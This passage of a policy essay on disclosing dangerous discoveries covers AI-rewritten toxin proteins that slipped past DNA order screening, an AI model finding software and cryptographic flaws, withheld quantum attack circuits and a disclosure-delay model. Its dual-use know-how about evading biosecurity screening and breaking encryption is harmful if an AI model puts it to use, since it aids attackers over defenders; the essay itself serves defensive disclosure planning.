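Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning also applies to toxic molecules, though they don't discuss them. A disclosure deadline makes sense when it pushes someone to finish a repair. If the MegaSyn team had given governments 90 days' notice and then published its list of molecules, nobody would have had a fix by then, and publication would only have revealed the molecules to attackers.

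This is a stronger argument against publishing than against warning people privately. A lab with a new poison could still tell the makers of detectors and treatments which class of chemical to prepare for. Instead of a publication deadline, it could set a date to review whether anybody has made progress.

The framework also helps a lab decide whom to call first. Publication helps attackers most if they can use a result but could not discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The same is roughly true of defenders, who benefit most from a warning if they can act on it and would not otherwise have known about the problem. A large technology company might find the problem without help, and a volunteer with no budget might be unable to act on a warning.

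Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. AI misuse often exploits social habits that no software patch can fix, such as trusting a familiar voice. In 2019, for example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

Since then, AI models have become very good at finding ordinary software flaws, which maintainers can patch. Coordinated disclosure is therefore much better suited to the flaws that a model like Mythos Preview finds than to the misuses that worried people in 2020. But disclosure doesn't change the model's skill, so the model will soon find more flaws.

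### Three warnings compared

| | Told first | Told next | Made public | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase Project (Microsoft) | DNA suppliers and a few US officials, from late 2023 | The suppliers' consortium, about July 2024 | Preprint in December 2024, *Science* in October 2025 | Screening software, though not completely |
| HAWK (Anthropic) | The scheme's designers, June 2026 | US government and industry partners, before publication | 28 July 2026 | Nothing in use needed a fix |
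| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Partner companies, some weeks before launch | Over 40 more organisations, April 2026 | The model's skill on 7 April 2026, the flaws one by one | About one in eight reported open-source flaws by November |

### The Paraphrase Project

DNA companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biological security. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether free AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its shape but no longer resembled anything on the lists. They produced thousands of versions of the toxin ricin, and the screening at two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, missed them.

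Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tested 10,000 versions and caught almost none. "That's the moment where my heart froze up," he says in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). But Wittmann says in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that the team wasn't necessarily surprised.

The team then had to decide whom it could safely tell. Beal's rule was to include anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, since "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". The Tech reports that at the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up the paper and advised Horvitz not to distribute it. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff, who were used to handling unpatched software flaws.

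For the next ten months, a small group from Microsoft, the DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software worked on a fix in secret. They extended the test to 72 proteins (62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins) so that the fix would catch more than rewritten ricin. Around July 2024 they told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has more than 40 member companies and organisations, about the flaw and the fix together. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, says in a Microsoft Research podcast that members were comforted to receive a ready-made solution.

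*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the rewritten proteins that seemed most likely to work. The remaining 3% is less alarming than it sounds, because those likelihoods were computer predictions, and later experiments on harmless stand-ins suggested that few such proteins would both work and escape detection.

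Incomplete coverage is probably a bigger weakness. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* points out that membership of the consortium is voluntary and some suppliers haven't joined. A customer refused by one company can look for another with weaker checks.

The fix will also become less effective over time. The updated tools still rely on some resemblance to known hazards, and Wittmann and colleagues warned in July 2026 that the tools would become ineffective if design software could make working proteins with almost no such resemblance. Software that predicts what an unfamiliar protein does might replace them, but no version is ready for use on real orders. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, which seems about right given how quickly the tools change.

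Microsoft's approach succeeded because an attacker with a rewritten toxin still needs the DNA, and a fairly small number of companies make it. Improving their checks protected many people at once, without anyone having to make ricin itself less dangerous. A lab with a hazard it can't patch should look for a similar checkpoint. In chemistry, the closest equivalent is the companies that make molecules to order, but they have no shared screening system to update.

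The team delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fix. It then faced a dispute over the data, because *Science* rejected the first version as too vague for others to reproduce and the journal's reviewers asked for details that the authors had withheld. The authors settled this by giving the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS describes three tiers of material, in rising order of how much they might help an attacker:

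- the rewritten protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening caught
- the code that produced them

Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of experts reviews each request. The committee explains any refusal, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The scheme also has rules for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for handing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

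This arrangement works well for people who build screening tools, since they can test their work on the hardest examples. It is less effective at stopping a trusted scientist with bad intentions, who would have the right affiliation and a plausible purpose. Each approved copy also adds to the risk of theft.

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check who sent a message. Its designers entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge. Anthropic set Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in HAWK, so the result was not accidental, but the steps that followed are useful to any lab with a surprising result about encryption.

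*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model found a better attack on HAWK after about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000. For one small version of HAWK, the attack reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

Anthropic ran the full attack to confirm that it worked, and asked academics to check its findings. It told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the result and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers therefore had four to eight weeks' notice, less than the usual 90 days, but HAWK was not yet in use, so no users were waiting for a fix.

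The designers can restore the scheme's strength by doubling its key size, although small keys were one of its attractions. Publishing the full attack could hardly have helped a criminal, and it gave NIST a good reason to reconsider adopting the scheme.

A similar flaw in encryption already in use would be much harder to handle. Anthropic raises this possibility and says that academics, industry and governments need to work out an answer together. Engineers can switch to another method, but the old one may be built into browsers, bank cards and machines that nobody has updated in years. Replacing it everywhere could take far longer than 90 days. Attackers who have stored old encrypted messages could also read them even after the replacement.

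The finder couldn't keep such a warning fully private either, because millions of organisations would have to act on it. Even just advising everyone to stop using a certain method would show attackers where to point their own AI models. A sensible order would be to tell the standards agency first, then the few companies that carry most of the world's encrypted traffic. The public advice to switch would come next, and the details of the attack much later.

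Checking the result could take up much of the time available. In the same project, Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If a result seemed to break the full version, the lab should tell the standards agency in confidence before it finishes checking, because a false alarm shared with a few specialists is easy to withdraw.

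### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published only hashes, which are codes computed from the details of each flaw. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can use the hashes to check that they haven't been changed.

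Microsoft kept its entire discovery quiet until there was a fix, whereas Anthropic announced the danger while almost all the flaws were still unfixed. I think both choices were reasonable. Anybody could download the tools that rewrote ricin, so the idea alone would have helped an attacker. Attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview, and the announcement gave companies a reason to speed up their repairs.

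Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Fixing the flaws has been much slower, at least in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws and knew of patches for 97. Openwall (2026) relayed these figures to the open-source community. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

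By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck had counted only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The difference may be partly due to later patches and to patches that the ledger doesn't yet show as fixes.

Even by Anthropic's count, most of the reported flaws still had no known fix. In May, Anthropic could fairly say that many were within their 90 days. That explanation is weaker in November, because the 90 days for every flaw reported by May ran out in August.

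Some of the reports may also be wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers wanted them sooner. The 94% also counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that November's totals were lower than October's partly because many reports were duplicates. VulnCheck, which had questioned an earlier confirmation rate of 91%, cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Only one of the five findings Mythos reported in curl was a real vulnerability.

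Maintainers have to investigate a false report before dismissing it, so sending them thousands of reports can delay the repair of serious flaws. A lab with many flaws to report should start with the most serious, include a proposed fix where it can, and agree with each project on how quickly to send reports.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. The credits can also help with writing fixes, but someone who knows the program still has to review each fix. When businesses used another Anthropic model on their own code, they patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the businesses not having to wait for volunteers. The next few million dollars would probably do more good if spent on maintainers' wages than on model credits.

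Other people are finding the same flaws as Anthropic. VulnCheck noticed several cases in which a patch seems to have appeared before Anthropic's report. The company AISLE also found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. If two well-meaning groups can find the same flaw within months of each other, an attacker can too, so keeping a flaw secret for ninety days is riskier than it used to be.

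Anthropic widened access on 6 October. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers, each with the company's most capable models and fewer automatic blocks on hacking requests. The original Glasswing members are moving to a tier called Specialized Access.

### Should a company choose its own defenders?

Project Glasswing let Anthropic, a private company with a commercial interest in the choice, decide who received the strongest defensive tool available. The project's partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services sell access to Anthropic's models. Once participants used up their free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. By then many would have built their security work around the model. JPMorganChase got it at launch, while a small bank with the same weaknesses had to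 wait.

Anthropic's best reply is that the partners maintain software everybody uses. A small bank's employees use the same browsers and operating systems as JPMorganChase's, so they benefit when Apple or Google fixes a flaw. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Releasing the model to everyone in April would have been fairer, but attackers would have got it on the same day as the volunteers who maintain those projects.

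Letting Anthropic choose was also faster. An independent committee would have needed months to agree on criteria, and the company expected competitors to have similar models soon.

I find these replies convincing for shared software but much less so for everything else. Hospitals and water companies often run programs that nobody else uses, and Apple's repairs don't fix those. If attackers get a rival model before these organisations get access, the organisations are worse off than the partners, and they can't appeal to whoever decided who got access first.

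Letting the finder choose makes sense for the first few weeks, when delay is harmful and the finder knows the most. After that, the company should publish its criteria and accept applications, as Anthropic partly did in October, and an outside body should take over the choice. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might be ideal for this work in the medium term.

The Paraphrase Project attracted less suspicion, probably because Microsoft had no DNA business to protect. The project also gave the fix to every member of the consortium, including fierce competitors. But the first suppliers heard about the problem because Horvitz could get their chief executives on the phone. Someone without his contacts would have struggled to reach the right people.

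### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a policy proposal published in June 2024, addresses this problem by adapting the software system to AI models. A finder, such as an AI company or an independent researcher, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator checks the reports and passes the important ones to defenders. These are mainly groups of government agencies, each led by one agency, though AI companies and firms that rent out computing power can also help. The public is told only after the defenders have had time to prepare.

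The proposal identified four gaps in the arrangements of the time:

- **Evaluation:** There were no robust tests for dangerous capabilities, and experts didn't agree on which capabilities counted.
- **Reporting:** Finders had several reasons to keep quiet.
- **Coordination:** The government had trouble making use of the reports that companies already had to send it.
- **Defence:** For some risks, especially new ones such as models that deceive people or act on their own, no agency was clearly in charge.

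A clearinghouse would address the last three but not the first, which the proposal took as given. This limitation is serious because a coordinator that can't tell a dangerous report from a trivial one will be in the same position as an open-source maintainer with a thousand unchecked bug reports.

Two hypothetical cases show how the system might work. In the first, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking. The developer tells the coordinator, and the government and AI developers use the model's hacking ability to strengthen critical infrastructure. In the second, somebody improves an open-source tool for biological design so that it gives real help with designing pathogens. Nobody can take the tool back, so the government tracks its progress and gradually develops countermeasures.

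Project Glasswing later resembled the first case, except that Anthropic did the coordinator's job. When the proposal came out, Microsoft's team was already secretly dealing with something like the second case. The team did better than the hypothetical government and had a fix ready in under a year. However, it had found a weakness in a checkpoint, whereas the imagined tool would have made the pathogens themselves more dangerous.

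The mandatory reports came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, seven months after the proposal appeared, and Congress has not created a coordinator. The voluntary framework of June 2026 gives officials early access to some models before release, but it wasn't designed to pass warnings to hospitals or software maintainers.

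The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, is the nearest thing AI companies have to a clearinghouse. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This lets one developer warn another that a capability may soon appear in its models. But sharing is voluntary, and most of the people who would have to build defences work outside these companies.

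In biology, IBBIS may come to fill this role. Alexanian wants it to help AI developers notify the people who must respond to a discovery before the developers publish it. IBBIS is a nonprofit that already stores the Paraphrase data, so it has some practice at keeping secrets and judging requests. Chemistry has nothing comparable, so a company in the position of MegaSyn's makers would still have to find the people to warn by itself.

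A government clearinghouse would create its own risk by collecting many of the most dangerous discoveries in one place. Spies would want to break into it, and some of the government's own agencies might want to use what it held. The United States already has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for its own operations. If the clearinghouse fed reports into that process, finders who wanted the flaws fixed would soon stop reporting to it. The law would need to require the clearinghouse to pass each warning to the people who can act on it, and ban it from sharing the details with anyone who wants a weapon.

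## Choosing what to publish

After a lab warns the defenders, it has to decide what to publish. It has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, but these compromises have often failed.

### Six options, from a complete paper to silence

| What the lab releases | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | What science loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete paper | Everything they need to check the result and build on it | The same | Nothing |
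| A paper without the methods | The nature of the threat and a rough idea of its size | The idea, and good reason to think it works | The chance to repeat the work or catch its mistakes |
| Details for vetted readers only | Full details for those who qualify | The idea, and a chance to steal a copy or pose as a reader | The contributions of outsiders and newcomers |
| Proof that the result exists | A warning they can check for themselves | Near certainty that a solution exists, and the name of someone who has it | The method, and whatever others would have built on it |
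| A bare warning | A reason to act, if they believe it | A hint about where to look | The method and the evidence |
| Nothing | Only what the lab tells them privately | Nothing, until somebody leaks or rediscovers the result | The result itself, and other labs may repeat the dangerous work |

Publishing the complete paper is the best choice when the danger is small or when, as with HAWK, nobody yet depends on the broken system. Leaving out the methods does little to reduce the danger when the main hazard is the idea itself, as it was with MegaSyn and the mousepox virus.

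A warning without details is enough if defenders can act on it. People can stop using a certain type of lock without knowing how to pick it, but someone designing a better lock probably needs to know how.

Vetted readers can also tell the public how worried to be. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers its new results on lattices, the mathematics behind several encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Two weeks later the cryptographers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that Anthropic's new attack would need vastly more computation to break the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. They recommended continuing the move to those standards.

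Keeping the matter quiet until then was harder. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees, researchers claiming to have seen the findings, and alarmed chatter among cryptographers. A hint from an employee is an unapproved warning with no details, and it frightens people without telling them what to do.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

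In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The result was no accident, since both teams had set out to learn whether the virus could spread that way, but the dispute over their papers is probably the best test of redaction in biology.

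In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods or the mutations. It wanted the full details shared privately with health officials and researchers who had a good reason to see them. The government never found a workable way to do this, because someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and export controls and freedom of information law were also obstacles. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta that September.

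A World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication in February 2012. The advisory board changed its mind in March after reading revised manuscripts, and voted to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June, and laboratories that monitor bird flu could then check their samples for the mutations.

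Redaction failed here largely because nobody had prepared a way to share the missing parts. A lab today could ask a body such as IBBIS, which already controls access to Microsoft's data on rewritten toxins, to control access to whatever the paper leaves out. The lab should ask before submitting the paper, because reviewers will want to know how other scientists can check the work.

### Google's hidden circuits

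The best-documented recent test comes from quantum computing. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, web traffic and electronic passports. Each user has a secret number and publishes a second number calculated from it. The system is safe only while nobody can work out the secret number from the published one. A large enough quantum computer could do so, using a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994.

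Nobody has built a quantum computer that large. Capacity is usually measured in logical qubits, the machine's error-corrected units of information. The record in July 2026 was just under 100, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney of Google Quantum AI found a way to cut the resources needed for a quantum attack on encryption roughly tenfold. He had published similar improvements before, because people planning a defence need to know what resources an attack would take. This time he met resistance, Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that a machine able to break this encryption would exist within years. If so, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their encryption in time.

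The team compromised by publishing the computing resources the attack would need and withholding the circuits, the lists of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues reported that 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, basic operations that use a lot of a quantum computer's resources, would be enough for the attack. A second version used 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier figure, could find a Bitcoin user's secret number in about nine minutes.

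The researchers gave the figures because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off replacing their encryption. But an unsupported claim could frighten people into selling cryptocurrency, so they wanted to show the figures were real. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google consulted the US government, and they urge other teams to follow the same approach.

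### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that feel identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

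Google replaced the conversation with a computer program that ran the secret circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates. Google then published a certificate that the circuit had passed, which anyone could verify without seeing the circuit. The program derived the inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, to stop Google from picking easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing.

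The proof covered a single step called point addition, which the full attack repeats 28 times. Some reports, including PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), give the gate count for this step, between two and three million, as if it were the total for the whole attack.

### The forgery and the reproduction

In April the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that it had a circuit better than Google's on every measure, with fewer qubits and, absurdly, no Toffoli gates. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company's researcher Keegan Ryan had exploited bugs in Google's checking program. Google fixed them, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper on 15 April. The bugs didn't affect Google's scientific claims, but for about two weeks nobody could have told its proof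 from a forgery by checking the certificate.

A proof of this kind requires people to trust software instead of experts. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for producing a proof. A lab that wants to use this method should pay outsiders to attack the software before it announces anything.

The secret lasted two months. Bischoff says it lasted only a few days, but that doesn't fit the dates. At the start of June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, also released the code.

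Schrottenloher took the overall plan of the attack from Google's paper, which described it openly. The main idea for the most computationally demanding part came from an October 2025 paper by Gidney and others at Google about a different quantum algorithm. That algorithm also needs efficient multiplication, so the team had already published the trick it was now trying to hide. Gidney knew this at the time and writes that "we didn't expect the proofs to survive the year."

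Before withholding a method, a lab should review its own papers, talks and shared code. If a competent outsider could assemble the method from them, the lab can expect withholding it to delay others only briefly, if at all.

### Gidney's reasons for openness, and the case for delay

Gidney now thinks researchers should publish such results openly. His first reason is that announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. The mathematician George Dantzig once solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework. Finally, criminals and spies can learn whom to threaten from a proof that someone holds the secret. If code-breaking quantum computers already existed, Gidney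 says, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew how to carry out the attack with far fewer resources.

Science lost something as well, because for two months nobody outside the team could check the design or improve on it. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who was himself an author of the Google paper, called the approach "academic censorship with ZK", according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*. (ZK is short for zero-knowledge.)

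All three of Gidney's reasons are stronger arguments against announcing that a secret exists than against keeping one. Microsoft's team worked on its DNA screening problem for ten months without saying so publicly, so it drew no outside attention and nobody knew whom to threaten. Gidney's own discovery stayed unpublished for most of a year, and no one seems to have matched it until Google announced that it existed. His experience is good evidence against publishing a proof without the result, but not much evidence about a quiet delay while defenders work on a fix.

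Babbush and colleagues argue for delay by comparing their result to flaws in hardware or technical standards, which finders keep quiet for longer than ordinary software flaws because they are harder to fix. The delay also did defenders fairly little harm, since they had the estimate of the computing resources the attack would need and nobody had a machine that could run it.

However, Google plans to finish replacing its own vulnerable encryption in 2029, and many organisations will take longer, so keeping the circuits secret for a few months would not cover the whole transition. Trail of Bits adds that details should eventually be published, usually about 30 days after a fix, because some defenders need them.

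### Szilard's campaign for silence

In early 1939, weeks after German chemists reported splitting uranium, Leo Szilard began asking other physicists to withhold their results on whether the reaction released extra neutrons. If it did, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard and a colleague detected the neutrons at Columbia University that March. Enrico Fermi, whose group there had found them too, reluctantly agreed to delay publication.

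Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had made the same discovery and refused to keep it secret. The team published in March and again in April, and the Americans then published too. Within days of the second French paper, German scientists wrote to their government about the possibility of nuclear explosives. One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as the formula for the unilateralist's curse would suggest.

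Szilard had more success in 1940. He got Fermi to withhold a measurement suggesting that very pure graphite would help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists measured graphite, probably using impure samples, and judged it unsuitable. Their project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much withholding the measurement mattered, because cost also influenced the German choice.

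By then the war had given physicists in America and Britain a shared reason to keep quiet, and a committee had begun to review sensitive American papers before journals printed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A lab that suddenly stops publishing on a subject could likewise give itself away.

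### A model of delay

Withholding a result is most useful if the secret lasts until defenders have a fix. A simple model gives a rough idea of the odds. Suppose that rediscovery is equally likely in every month, and that the average wait for it is m months. The chance that the secret survives for t months is then:

e^(−t/m)

If a fix takes six months and the average wait is 12 months, the chance is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, where e is about 2.718. If the average wait is two months, the chance is e^(−3), or about 5%.

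| Average wait for rediscovery | 1-month fix | 3-month fix | 6-month fix | 12-month fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 61% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 85% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 12 months | 92% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 36 months | 97% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

The 5% figure understates the value of delay, because even a secret that gets out before the fix is ready protects people for a while. If the average wait before the secret gets out is m months and the fix takes t months, the secret lasts for an average of m × (1 − e^(−t/m)) of those t months. With a two-month average wait and a six-month fix, that is 1.9 months, which may be enough to protect the most important systems if defenders fix those first.

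The model rests on several assumptions:

- The chance of rediscovery stays the same every month. In reality it probably rises as tools improve and related papers appear.
- Any rediscovery ends the secret. But a second finder may also keep quiet, so the model can be too gloomy.
- Nobody leaks or steals the result. A lab can include leaks by adding the two monthly rates. If rediscovery takes 12 months on average and a leak takes 24, the combined average is 8 months, and the chance of lasting six months falls from 61% to 47%.
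- Defenders start work at once and know how long the fix will take.

The hardest part is estimating m. Google's secret lasted two months after the announcement, but under this model, that single wait is reasonably compatible with an average from about two weeks to more than six years. A lab will learn more by counting the groups that have the right tools and a reason to look.

### How publicity and AI shorten the wait

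If twice as many equally capable groups search for the same result, the average wait until one of them finds it halves. If a fix takes six months, the chance that the result stays secret until the fix is ready falls from 61% to 37% when the average wait drops from 12 months to 6. A lab that announces it is withholding a result may attract more searchers and so lose much of the time it hoped to gain.

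Google's announcement quickly led other people to work on the same problem. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to improve circuits for the same step. Gidney attributes the contest directly to Google's paper. More than a hundred people took part, using AI agents and building on one another's entries. EtherWorld reports that the contest checked entries with the program Google had built for its proof, so the tool for hiding the circuits helped other people improve on them.

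By 26 July the best entry used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The product of these two numbers is less than half of Google's. Long and colleagues warn that the results aren't directly comparable, partly because the contest set a slightly easier task. But a version adapted for the full attack used 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, both still below Google's figures. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reported a circuit with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's published limit on gates.

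AI can also do much of the searching without many people. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) used a model to propose circuits and a separate program to check and score them. In seven of eight tasks, the circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best known designs. In the eighth, the search found a new design for a calculation used in attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography.

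林 (2026) reports in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* that the elliptic-curve task took about 53 hours, with people giving the initial instructions and occasionally asking the model to search more widely. By October other people had published good circuits to learn from, so this doesn't show that AI could have uncovered Google's secret in 53 hours. But a lab that estimates m from the number of human experts in a field will probably overestimate it.

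AI will probably help others rediscover a withheld result sooner, especially where a computer can check each attempt, as it can for circuits, software flaws and many mathematical results. Secrets in biology and chemistry may last longer, because somebody still has to grow a virus or make a chemical to learn whether it works. A lab that withholds a mathematical result should assume that other people are already using AI to work on the same problem.

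### A warning about internet encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI warned of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at each company had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Three days before the warning, the National Security Agency had advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

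The statement is close to a bare warning. According to it, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the new US post-quantum standards, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Publishing so little seems a good choice here, because defenders can replace the old methods with existing standards without knowing the details. The warning is also easier to believe than most, since two rivals and a government agency agree on the remedy. Both companies have moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

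The statement's drawback is that, like any public warning about encryption, it gives attackers a hint. According to the statement, American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third may find one soon. If the average wait were six months, which is only a guess, the details would have about a 31% chance of staying secret for the seven months until the end of June 2027. If an organisation needs three years to replace its encryption, the chance of the details staying secret that long would be about 0.25%. Such organisations should protect their most sensitive data first, and expect the attack to become public before they finish.

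## What to set up before a discovery happens

Most of what a lab needs in the days after a dangerous discovery, such as an encrypted laptop and an official's phone number, is cheap to arrange beforehand. But when Ekins suggested trying VX, nobody at the company seems to have asked what they would do if the model succeeded. Few developers of similar tools document any precautions.

### How many developers take precautions

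The broadest survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (February 2026), covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024, including tools that design proteins and drug molecules. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, such as a filter on harmful outputs or a limit on who could use the model, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment from before their release.

Of the general-purpose language models from the leading AI companies, 95% had at least one safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other models in the database. These language models made up over half of the models with safeguards, and fewer than 20 specialised tools had any. In an earlier survey of more than 360 models, Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, under 3% had safeguards.

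These figures probably understate how careful developers are. Epoch AI worked from published papers, so it would miss a drug company that keeps its model in-house and guards it well. The Frontier Model Forum describes access controls as widely used for biological tools, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count unless the Forum means mainly commercial tools.

Many tools don't need a safeguard. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a rating of 57 of the most advanced biological tools. The raters placed 13 in the high-concern category and 15 in a middle category that calls for case-by-case assessment. The other 29, about half, fell in neither. The share needing attention is probably lower among less advanced tools. A missing safeguard matters much more on one of the 13 high-concern tools than on a model that predicts whether a pill will dissolve.

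But developers usually decide for themselves which kind of tool they have. Many machine-learning papers include a checklist with a question about safeguards for releasing anything with a high risk of misuse. *On the Selectivity of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (2026) answered that the question did not apply because its data and models were not high risk. *Probe Before You Edit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve drug molecules, discussed dual-use risks in an appendix but documented no safeguards. Both answers may be reasonable, and two papers are only an illustration. But a reader can't tell from a one-line answer how carefully anyone considered the risk.

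Scientists also get little practice at thinking about misuse. In *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 survey of life scientists, 70% had received training on laboratory accidents, 13% on deliberate misuse and 7% on the release of hazardous information. The percentages are rough, since one part of the survey had only 17 respondents. They fit the mousepox case, in which the review committees considered whether the virus might escape but not whether readers might misuse the published work.

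### Six things to arrange

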